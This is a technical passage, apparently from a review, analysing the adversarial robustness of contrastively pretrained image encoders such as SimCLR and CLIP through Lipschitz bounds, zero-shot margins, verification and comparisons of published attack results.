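The theorems also hold after fine-tuning, but only with the fine-tuned encoder's sensitivity score. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, and fine-tuning that starts from a trained linear probe. The table gives robust accuracy, with the final encoder's sensitivity score in brackets.

| Pretraining → new task | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
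|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

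Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but made the encoder nine times as sensitive and removed nearly all its robustness. With the ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning did better than the probe. That encoder was already very sensitive on the enlarged CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, and adapting it to them reduced its sensitivity. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high sensitivity score before transfer may indicate that fine-tuning is needed, though two encoders and three tasks are weak evidence for a rule.

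Here too, the encoder's score alone doesn't determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning from a trained probe produced a less sensitive encoder than fine-tuning alone (6.44 compared with 8.93), but the model was less robust. Its longest weight row was 4.42, compared with 1.31, so the product wS in Theorem 1 was more than twice as large. The attack also raised its loss more, by 14.1 compared with 8.7.

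Robustness also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during training for seven ways of adapting an image encoder that had no adversarial pretraining. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday object photographs, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 rose to about 25% after about 400 steps, then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps.

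Çağatan and colleagues' comparison of eight encoders comes closer to the case of contrastive pretraining. For attacks tailored to each image, the rank correlation between the encoders' accuracy loss on ImageNet and on new tasks was 0.79 with linear probes but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, where one perturbation must work on all images, it was 0.83 with linear probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning. Correlations from eight encoders are rough, but the gap between 0.79 and 0.12 is what one would expect if fine-tuning replaces much of the original sensitivity to tailored attacks.

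Adversarial training on the new task can limit the loss of robustness, but the result still depends on the initialization. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) found in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that, with a robust encoder, a linear probe can outperform full fine-tuning on some datasets. They then initialized adversarial fine-tuning with an adversarially trained linear probe to preserve more of the encoder's robustness.

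### The margin of a zero-shot classifier

Zero-shot classification with CLIP leaves the encoder unchanged, so Theorem 2 applies directly. The rows of W are the classes' text embeddings t_j, scaled to length 1. The classifier Radford and colleagues describe has no offsets, and its temperature cancels in the theorem because it multiplies every score.

If two text embeddings have cosine similarity ρ, they are √(2 − 2ρ) apart, so the prediction cannot switch from y to j as long as the features move by less than

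(s_y − s_j) / √(2 − 2ρ).

For example, suppose two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the image's similarity to the first is 0.05 higher than to the second. The embeddings are √0.4, or about 0.63, apart, so a change to the normalised image features smaller than 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08, cannot make the image more similar to the second. A change of 0.08 turns the feature vector by about 4.5 degrees.

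Xia and colleagues derive the exact limit for features that stay on the unit sphere. The prediction does not change as long as the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features exceeds √(1 − (s_y − s_j)²/(2(1 − ρ))). In the example, this threshold is 0.9969, which corresponds to a distance less than 0.1% larger than the one from Theorem 2.

A text similarity of 0.8 is realistic, since *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between CLIP's embeddings of different prompts. Images are much less similar to texts. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), the similarity between a CIFAR-10 image and its correct label peaks at around 0.25. The winning class therefore often has a low score, and a lead of 0.05 is a fifth of a score of 0.25.

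The safe distance also depends on the list of classes, which the user chooses. If an image's prediction stays the same, adding a class can lower the minimum in Theorem 2 but cannot raise it, because the minimum then covers one more boundary. A longer list can also change the prediction on clean images. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a CLIP model on the insect photographs in CIFAR-100. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% with only the five insect classes on the list to 57.0% with all 100 classes. They trace such errors to small margins between the correct description and its competitors, so an attacker would often need to move the features only slightly.

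### From feature distance to cosine similarity

Another way to analyse a zero-shot classifier is to bound the change in each similarity separately. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove such a bound for the features u and v that two versions of an encoder give the same image. The proof works for any two nonzero vectors, so u and v can equally be the clean and attacked features of one encoder. For any text embedding t,

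|cos(u, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ 2‖u − v‖ / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖).

To see why, write û, v̂ and t̂ for the three vectors scaled to length 1. The difference between the cosines is ⟨t̂, û − v̂⟩, which is at most ‖û − v̂‖ by Cauchy–Schwarz. Adding and subtracting v/‖u‖ splits û − v̂ into two parts:

û − v̂ = (u − v)/‖u‖ + v(1/‖u‖ − 1/‖v‖).

The first part has length ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. The second has length |‖v‖ − ‖u‖|/‖u‖, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. Their sum is therefore at most 2‖u − v‖/‖u‖. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, and the result is the smaller of the two bounds.

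Schlarmann and colleagues use this bound to justify a method of making CLIP robust, because if the retrained encoder's features stay close to the original ones, so do all its similarities to texts. Theorem 2 is better for certifying a prediction. If the features already have length 1, each similarity changes by at most ‖u − v‖. Treating the two classes separately allows one similarity to fall by that much while the other rises equally, so a lead of 0.05 is safe only up to a feature change of 0.025. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, Theorem 2 allows a change of 0.08, because the embeddings point in similar directions and a small change to the image features shifts both similarities by similar amounts.

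Theorem 2 also applies to features before normalisation, since dividing an image's features by their length does not change which class scores highest. If the features have length 10, the lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 0.5 in the unnormalised scores, and the safe feature change becomes 0.79. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 12.2. A global Lipschitz constant could therefore certify this prediction only if it were below about 0.065, or 0.0065 for the normalised features.

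## How large the Lipschitz constant of a real encoder is

Nobody knows L with any precision for large contrastive encoders. Upper bounds are easy to compute but usually far too high to guarantee anything, while attacks and gradients give only lower bounds.

### When a global bound is empty

If an encoder scales its features to length 1, as CLIP does, a bound Lε of 2 or more gives no information, since no two features can be more than 2 apart. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 6.1. *LORE* (2025), a paper on robust visual encoders, uses the same conversion in a proof. At this radius, a global Lipschitz constant is informative only if it is below 2/6.1, or about 0.33.

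Guaranteeing a prediction requires a much smaller constant. If two class centres are perpendicular, a feature vector at one of them is 0.71 from the boundary, so L must be below 0.12. In the CLIP example with a safe feature change of 0.08, L must be below 0.013.

A constant that low is conceivable. Two images whose pixel values differ by 0.25 in root mean square are about 97 apart in ℓ2, so an encoder can place their features 1 apart with an average slope of only 0.01 between them.

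All these thresholds are for pixel values from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same encoder's Lipschitz constant is 255 times smaller.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The standard upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has an ℓ2 constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The ReLU has constant 1. A network with matrices W₁ to W_K and ReLUs between them therefore satisfies

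L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, explain. Power iteration estimates each norm cheaply. It multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose in turn, rescaling each time, until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Stopping too early underestimates the norm, so the product is a valid bound only if the iteration has converged.

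The product changes exponentially with depth:

| Norm of each layer | 5 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

For 50 layers to give a product below 0.33, their norms must average less than about 0.98.

SimCLR's standard encoder is a residual network, in which most blocks add their input x to a computed change φ(x). The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that if φ has Lipschitz constant K, the block has constant at most 1 + K. This bound is never below 1, however small the weights. If K = 1 in each of the 16 blocks of a 50-layer residual network, the product of these bounds is 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

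The true constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' norms, because one layer may shrink the directions that the previous layer stretched. Suppose a first layer doubles one feature and multiplies another by 0.1, and a second layer multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and doubles the other. Both layers have norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but together the layers multiply each feature by 0.2.

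SeqLip, one of the methods Luo and colleagues review, tightens the product bound by comparing the directions that successive layers stretch most. If those directions were random and independent, and each layer stretched only one direction strongly, every pair of neighbouring layers would reduce the bound by a factor of about π. But in trained networks the directions aren't independent, so dividing the product bound by a power of π doesn't give a valid bound.

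### Lower bounds from gradients and attacks

For any two inputs, the distance between their features divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on L. Searching with gradients is more efficient than comparing pairs of inputs. The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value, and its spectral norm is the encoder's steepest slope at x. For a differentiable encoder, L is the largest such slope over all inputs. A program can search for it by changing x to increase the slope, but it may stop at a local maximum, so the result is still only a lower bound.

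CLEVER, another method in the survey by Luo and colleagues, samples slopes of a classifier's scores around an input and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest ones. The end point of the fitted distribution is an estimate of the maximum slope, not a certified bound, because it may be too high or too low.

A successful attack on CLIP can show little about L. In the earlier example, an attacker has to move the features by at least 0.08 to change the answer. Success at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 then proves only that L is at least 0.013, far below the 0.33 at which the bound becomes vacuous. An encoder can be vulnerable even if its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is small, because tiny changes to 150,528 pixel values add up to a large ℓ2 perturbation.

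Random noise is an even weaker test. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) approximates how far small noise n moves CLIP's features as the length of Jn, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. If an encoder responds to only one direction in pixel space, the root mean square component of random noise in that direction is 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, of the noise's length. An attacker can put a perturbation of the same length entirely in that direction and move the features about 388 times as far. The same paper argues that attacked images can be "falsely stable", meaning that noise moves their features less than it moves the features of clean images.

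No one appears to have published a measurement of the global Lipschitz constant of CLIP or of DINO, a widely used image encoder trained without labels or captions. *LORE*, for example, assumes Lipschitz continuity in its analysis.

### A measured slope of 0.058

Chen, Fu and colleagues measured a contrastive encoder, though one trained with labels. They plotted the distance between two images' features against the distance between their pixels, then took the slope of the line from the origin that touches the curve. The slope was 0.058 for ordinary images and 0.040 for augmented ones. A third figure, 0.041, is for the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. This figure relates distances between compressed features to distances between reconstructed images.

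They call 0.058 relatively high and conclude that assuming a Lipschitz encoder is unrealistic. The figure is high only compared with their other two. It can't be compared with the threshold of 0.33, because a slope measured between different photographs can miss a much steeper slope towards a nearby adversarial example. If 0.058 were a global constant for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack at 8/255 could move the features by at most 0.10. That would be hard to reconcile with how easily such attacks defeat ordinary contrastive encoders.

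The comparison with augmented images is also uneven. For each pair of images, it uses the smallest ratio of feature distance to pixel distance among ten generated augmentations, which lowers the result by construction.

Memorising random noise needn't require an extreme slope, though Chen, Fu and colleagues also argue that modern networks are not Lipschitz because they can memorise it. In the construction by Yang and colleagues, each class score has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 2 divided by the smallest distance between classes. On CIFAR-10's training images, this constant is 9.4 for the true labels and 16 for random ones.

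### Formal verification

Verification methods are designed to give a valid upper bound that is much tighter than the product of norms. For ReLU networks, Fast-Lip computes a local upper bound within a perturbation ball. It fixes the ReLUs that stay on or stay off throughout the ball and takes the worst case over those that can switch. LipSDP instead describes all activation functions with quadratic constraints and solves a single convex optimisation problem.

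LipMIP finds the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant by integer programming. In the worst case, it has to consider every on/off combination of the ReLUs that can switch. Thirty such ReLUs allow about a billion combinations, and a large encoder has far more. Luo and colleagues report that even approximating the constant well is intractable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

A verifier can also check the features directly, without computing L. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, define a robust radius that needs no labels. Take an image x and another image x⁻ that serves as its negative, and let u and v be their clean features scaled to length 1. The robust radius is the largest ℓ∞ radius within which every perturbed image x' still has features more similar to u than to v, which means that

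⟨f(x'), u − v⟩ > 0.

The left-hand side is linear in f(x'), so a verifier for classifiers can treat u − v as one extra layer. The verifier returns a certified radius that is at most the true radius.

In Wang and Liu's experiments with small convolutional encoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average certified radius rose with the strength of the perturbations used in contrastive training, and so did the robust accuracy of a linear classifier on the features. For one encoder trained with perturbations of strength 4.4/255, about 90% of 500 CIFAR-10 images had average certified radii between 0.044 and 0.093, or roughly 11 to 24 brightness steps. A blurry photograph of a deer had a much smaller radius than a clear photograph of a dog.

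Wang and Liu prove that these encoder radii are upper bounds on the radii of a downstream classifier, so a large encoder radius allows a robust classifier but doesn't guarantee one. In their experiments, the average encoder radius was also at least as large as the average classifier radius.

Even the upper bound isn't reliable for every pair of images. The proof fits an extreme-value distribution to the similarities between x and its negatives and treats a higher fitted probability as a larger radius, without tracing the classifier's actual boundary. If x⁻ belongs to the same class as x, no downstream boundary has to separate them, and the classifier's radius can easily be larger. With ten random negatives and ten equally common classes, one negative on average shares x's class.

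### Why self-attention has no global constant

Many image encoders, including CLIP's most accurate versions, are transformers. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. A self-attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of transformed tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens.

Kim and colleagues proved that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens can be arbitrarily large. The simplest case has N tokens that are single numbers x₁ to x_N. Output i is the average of all x_j with weights proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j), for some constant a. When x_i = 0, all the weights are equal, and the derivative of output i with respect to x_i is

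1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N).

The variance has no upper limit. With a = 1 and tokens −s, 0 and s, the slope at the middle token is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. A small change to the middle token shifts weight from one outer token to the other, which changes the output more the further apart they are.

Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer that processes images has a finite Lipschitz constant on its actual inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor in practice. The restriction matters for certification, however, because a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, as Kim and colleagues point out. The range of each layer's inputs also depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

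A bound by Castin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, gives an idea of the scale. For one attention head and n tokens of length at most R, the constant is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where W_V transforms the tokens before averaging and A is the matrix used in the dot products. A common design cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and adds one summary token, so n = 197. If each token has 768 entries and normalisation gives it a length of √768, or about 27.7, the bound is roughly 37,000 even with ‖A‖ = ‖W_V‖ = 1. Multiplying 12 such factors gives about 10⁵⁵, before counting any other layers. Nobody would expect the true constant to be anywhere near that, but the bound can't rule it out.

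### Networks built to a fixed constant

An engineer can choose the architecture so that L is known in advance. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every vector, and a stack of such layers with ReLUs between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth.

The threshold of 0.33 assumes features of length 1, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still meet it if its features are long enough. If they all have length at least 10, scaling them to length 1 reduces the constant to at most 0.1. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) puts a robust prototype classifier on top of a Lipschitz network, so that the margin argument gives a safe radius for the input.

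For transformers, Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in self-attention with a squared distance and used the same matrix for both tokens in each comparison. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs. They tested it on predicting text one character at a time, where an ordinary transformer reached a test loss of 1.017 with 8 layers. After they also scaled the attention layers down to a constant below 1, the best loss was only slightly worse, at 1.029, but reaching it required 16 layers.

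Constraining a whole transformer lowers accuracy much more. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. One of its methods applies a polynomial to each matrix after every update to reduce singular values that are too large. A text model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

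The 10²⁶⁴ figure is again an upper bound, calculated from the components' constants. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was far from its worst case. These are language models, and a contrastive image encoder might lose more or less accuracy.

Newhouse and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Two of them, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, each classified about 45% of clean images correctly, but the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as ℓ2 attacks grew stronger. The bounds use root mean square size rather than ℓ2 length, and for a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, 15.2 corresponds to an ℓ2 bound of about 0.87. Both networks were far less accurate than Ghofrani and Jamshidi's SimCLR probe, which reached 86.65%, so the result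 doesn't show that a strong encoder can have such a low bound.

### Smoothing an encoder with noise

Randomised smoothing gives an existing encoder a known Lipschitz constant without retraining. As in Xia and colleagues' method, the user averages the encoder's features over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. If the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the original features have length at most 1, the averaged features have an ℓ2 constant of at most √(2/π)/s, or about 0.8/s, however large L was.

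Nearby images have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies. If two images are a distance t apart, their distributions differ in at most a fraction t/(s√(2π)) of their probability. Since no two feature vectors are more than 2 apart, the average feature vector changes by at most 2t/(s√(2π)).

Averaging over noisy copies of the input helps against ℓ∞ attacks on large images only if the noise is strong. A Lipschitz constant below 0.33 requires a noise level s above 2.4, which would obscure an image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. With s = 0.25, the constant is 3.2, and a feature margin of 0.2 guarantees that the answer stays the same for ℓ2 changes up to about 0.06. An ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm about 100 times as large. Estimating the average from a finite number of noisy copies also adds sampling error, and the encoder has to produce useful features for noisy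 images.

### Abstaining when L is too large

If L is too large for any guarantee, a classifier can still abstain on some inputs. Balcan and colleagues propose predicting a label only if the closest training example is within a distance t of the input's feature vector. A smaller t makes attacks harder but leads to more abstentions.

In the general version of their attack model, the attacker controls a random subspace of k of the d feature dimensions instead of a single random direction. Let r be the distance from the clean features to the nearest training example of another class, and m the number of training examples. The main term in their bound on the attacker's success rate is

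m · (c·t / (r√(1 − k/d)))^(d − k),

where c is a constant. Suppose c = 1, d = 512, m = 50,000 and t = r/2. If the attacker controls 256 dimensions, this term is about 10⁻³⁴. At 384 dimensions the fraction in brackets reaches 1, and the guarantee disappears.

Balcan and colleagues report high robust accuracy with few refusals on contrastive features learned with or without labels. Their experiments use their own attack model, in which the attacker can move the features only within a randomly chosen subspace. An attacker who changes pixels can choose the direction instead. Because the image has 150,528 pixel values and the encoder outputs only 512 features, this attacker may be able to push the features in any direction, though not equally far in each. If a push ends close to a training example of another class, the classifier gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

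## Whether ordinary contrastive pretraining makes features smooth

Two papers from 2022 make opposite predictions about how ordinary contrastive training affects robustness. Pang and colleagues argue that pulling views of the same image together lowers an encoder's Lipschitz constant and so makes its features naturally robust. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues argue that pushing different images apart leaves classes poorly separated, so smaller perturbations can change a prediction.

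### The argument from aligned views

Pang and colleagues give what they call a heuristic argument that SimCLR reduces the Lipschitz constant. An ideal training method would take pairs of inputs at most c apart and minimise the distance between their features, which would directly reduce how much the features change between nearby inputs. SimCLR minimises the same feature distance for two views of one image, so it also reduces the Lipschitz constant if the two views count as nearby inputs.

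Bringing the features of two crops of an image close together does not guarantee that the features are smooth at the scale of an attack. Two crops of a CIFAR-10 photograph can easily be 10 apart in ℓ2, while an attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 changes the image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2. If training brings the features of those crops within 0.1 of each other, the average slope between them is at most 0.01. An attack that met the same slope would move the features by at most 0.017, but the slope right next to either crop can be much steeper than the average.

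Pang and colleagues accept that pixel distance doesn't work for alterations such as rotation, and propose measuring the distance between inputs by their difference in meaning instead. Two crops of a car are then close, as the argument requires. But the resulting bound limits how far features move for a given change in meaning, while the attacker's budget is measured in pixels. An adversarial image has the same meaning as the original, so the distance between them is almost zero. If its features still move far, the Lipschitz constant under this distance must be very large.

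Even if the views were close in pixels, the loss would reward a small average feature distance, not a small worst-case distance. The loss also pushes the features of different images apart, which sets a lower bound on L. Two unrelated unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are about 1.41 apart, and two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by 0.25 in root mean square are about 14 apart. An encoder that gives two such images unrelated features therefore has L of at least 0.1, however well it aligns the views of each image.

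Tests with image corruptions suggest that the smoothness SimCLR learns is mostly limited to its own augmentations. Gupta and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs. On average, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 33% more than a supervised network's. SimCLR was robust mainly to changes in brightness and contrast, which are among the augmentations it was trained to ignore.

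Some evidence supports the idea that aligning more kinds of views helps. Çağatan and colleagues used FGSM, at a tiny ℓ∞ radius of 0.25/255, to attack several versions of BYOL, a related method that pulls views together without negatives. The standard version kept 53% of its clean ImageNet accuracy, while a version trained without colour distortion kept 37%. However, the standard version also had higher clean accuracy (74.6% against 63.8%), and the study calls for more controlled experiments on augmentation.

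### What the RUSH experiments measure

Pang and colleagues' own results include a direct test of natural robustness, which plain SimCLR fails. Their method, RUSH, shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and classifies each image by a vote over 64 noisy copies. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with an 18-layer encoder, on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

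| Pretraining | Where noise is added | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Nowhere | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive | Classifier training and testing | 87.2% | 67.8% |
| Contrastive | Pretraining as well | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Supervised | Nowhere | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | Classifier training and testing | 65.4% | 37.6% |
| Supervised | Pretraining as well | 63.6% | 51.0% |

Pang and colleagues see the gap between the contrastive and supervised rows as a sign of natural robustness that the noise brings out. The contrastive features do tolerate this noise much better. When it enters only at the classifier stage, they lose about 5 points of clean accuracy, while the supervised features lose 22. But part of the gap may come from a weak supervised baseline, whose 87.6% clean accuracy is low for CIFAR-10.

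Tolerance of random noise also does not imply tolerance of attacks. This noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 9.6, over five times that of the largest attack, but its typical size along any one direction is only 0.17, while an attack can reach 1.74 along a single direction.

The accuracies under attack are probably too high as well. Three results point to a search that failed to find existing adversarial examples:

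- Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 80 increased accuracy slightly, from 77.5% to 78.3%, though a longer search should find more adversarial examples.
- Accuracy under AutoAttack was 79.5%, higher than the 77.8% under PGD, although AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD.
- Adversarial images made against a different, adversarially trained network reduced RUSH to 62.3%. Images made against RUSH itself left it at 79.9% in the same comparison.

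The last result is the most damaging because it shows that RUSH's true robust accuracy is at most 62.3%. An attacker who knows everything about RUSH can still use the images made against the other network.

The voting also gives no useful certificate at this radius. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of 0.6 in pixel space. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by 8/255, the new cube overlaps the old one along 94.8% of each side, but they share only 0.948 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁻⁷², of their volume. The votes on the two images therefore come from almost entirely different sets of noisy copies, and the smoothing argument doesn't guarantee that they agree.

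### The argument from same-class negatives

Gupta and colleagues argue in three steps. First, contrastive training treats every other image in the batch as a negative, including those of the anchor's own class (the class collisions in Arora and colleagues' bound). Training therefore pushes the features of all images apart, spreading them evenly over the unit sphere. Second, this even spread makes the distance between classes small relative to the distance within a class. Third, images then lie closer to a decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation can push them across it.

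The first step relies on earlier work by Wang and Isola, who showed that with very many negatives the contrastive loss splits into two parts. One rewards alignment of positive pairs, and the other rewards uniformity, an even spread of all images. Supervised contrastive training, which treats images of the same class as positives, spreads out the classes instead.

The theoretical version of the second step is loose because it compares the sphere's surface area per class with its surface area per image, and in high dimensions a large difference in area can correspond to a small difference in distance. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, dividing the area among 5,000 times as many points reduces their spacing by a factor of only about 1.07.

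Gupta and colleagues divided the average feature distance between images of different classes by the average for images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 1.19 for contrastive features and 1.98 for supervised contrastive ones. The ratio would be 1 if features were spread without regard to class, so contrastive training groups images by class, though much less tightly than training with labels.

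In the third step, Gupta and colleagues reason that deep classifiers are typically smooth, so a feature vector further from the boundary takes a larger pixel change to move across. This compares two encoders fairly only if they are equally smooth, because the guaranteed safe radius is the feature margin divided by L. An encoder with a margin of 0.1 and L = 0.1 is guaranteed safe up to a radius of 1, while an encoder with twice the margin but L = 0.4 is guaranteed safe only up to 0.5.

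The two arguments concern different parts of the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Contrastive training could make an encoder somewhat smoother, as Pang and colleagues believe, while also narrowing the margins, as Gupta and colleagues believe. Experiments have to settle which effect is larger.

### Attacks on CIFAR-10, and removing the negatives

Gupta and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks (ResNet-50) for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested a remedy that, during contrastive training, drops any negative whose features are very similar to the anchor's, on the assumption that the two images share a class. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features improve.

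| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| Contrastive, similar negatives dropped | 93.5% | 33.6% | 24.9% | 19.3% |

Ordinary contrastive training came last under every attack. Under AutoAttack, dropping similar negatives closed about half the gap with supervised contrastive training and put it slightly ahead of cross-entropy. This is the best evidence for the argument, because the two versions differ only in how they treat negatives. But the comparison is between accuracies, so the gain could come from wider margins, a smoother encoder or both.

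Higher clean accuracy does not explain greater robustness. Two earlier methods of removing same-class negatives reached about 95% accuracy on clean images but only about 15% under AutoAttack. In video classification on UCF101, a contrastive network was 16 points more accurate than a supervised one on clean clips, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 1/255 was only 4.0%, compared with 12.6% for the supervised network.

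Two other results limit the claim. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training did worse than cross-entropy under AutoAttack (11.9% against 13.6%), so comparing anchors with same-class positives doesn't always help. The differences also appear only at small radii or under weak attacks; under PGD at the usual 8/255, both the supervised and the contrastive CIFAR-10 networks scored 0.0%.

### Mixed results on ImageNet

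For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues used published networks, whose training differed in many ways. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 was 16.2% for the supervised network and 4.4% for SimCLR. BYOL, which uses no negative pairs, reached 17.3%. SwAV, which also uses no negative pairs but forces images to divide evenly among clusters, reached 10.8%. These results fit the view that spreading features evenly harms robustness.

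The results for vision transformers were less consistent. DINO, which also has no negatives, beat the supervised transformer under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 (51.5% to 47.0%) but did worse under PGD at 1/255 (14.1% to 27.5%). Leaving out negatives therefore did not make DINO more robust in general. MoCoV3, a contrastive method that updates one of its two encoders slowly, was far behind at both radii, with 27.9% and 2.4%.

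Çağatan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025 after comparing a supervised ResNet-50 with seven trained without labels: SimCLR, MoCoV3, BYOL, DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg. The last two keep the model from giving every image the same features by making the features uncorrelated. They averaged accuracy over 34 attacks, 18 tailored to each image and 16 universal.

MoCoV3 lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 46%, followed by BYOL and VICReg (48%), Barlow Twins (49%) and SimCLR (53%). The supervised network and DINO both lost 55%, and SwAV lost 57%. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet and that their findings contradict those of Gupta and colleagues.

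### Where the disagreement comes from

The two studies agree almost exactly when they use the same attack. The table compares their FGSM accuracies at 0.25/255 for the four ResNet-50s in both studies, alongside the average losses from 2025.

| Encoder | FGSM accuracy, 2022 | FGSM accuracy, 2025 | Average loss, tailored attacks | Average loss, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 59% | 50% |
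| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 61% | 44% |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 63% | 50% |
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 56% | 39% |

SimCLR does worse than the supervised network under tailored attacks in both studies. It moves ahead in the 2025 ranking only because of universal perturbations, which are a weaker threat. The average used in that ranking also includes attacks that do little to distinguish the encoders. One reduced every network's accuracy to zero, and another, which changes a single pixel, left every network within about 3 points of its clean accuracy.

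Differences in attack strength also affect the results. Under 40-step PGD at 0.25/255, SimCLR kept 10.9% accuracy in the 2022 study and 26.8% in the 2025 study. The 2025 figure is higher than SimCLR's accuracy under single-step FGSM at the same radius, which suggests that the later PGD was poorly tuned, perhaps with steps too large for such a small radius. The four encoders ranked in nearly the same order in both studies, with BYOL first and the supervised network second.

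The reversal for MoCoV3 comes from the architecture and the supervised network MoCoV3 is compared with. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the MoCoV3 ResNet-50 kept 57% of its clean accuracy and the supervised ResNet-50 kept 51%. Among transformers, MoCoV3 kept 61% and the supervised network of Gupta and colleagues kept 76%. Çağatan and colleagues tested the same MoCoV3 transformer and got the same FGSM accuracy, 46.7%, but did not test a supervised transformer.

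Training length had little effect on robustness. Extending MoCoV3's training from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised its clean accuracy from 68.9% to 74.6% but reduced its average loss under tailored attacks only from 56% to 54%. For SwAV, going from 100 to 800 epochs reduced the loss from 66% to 63%.

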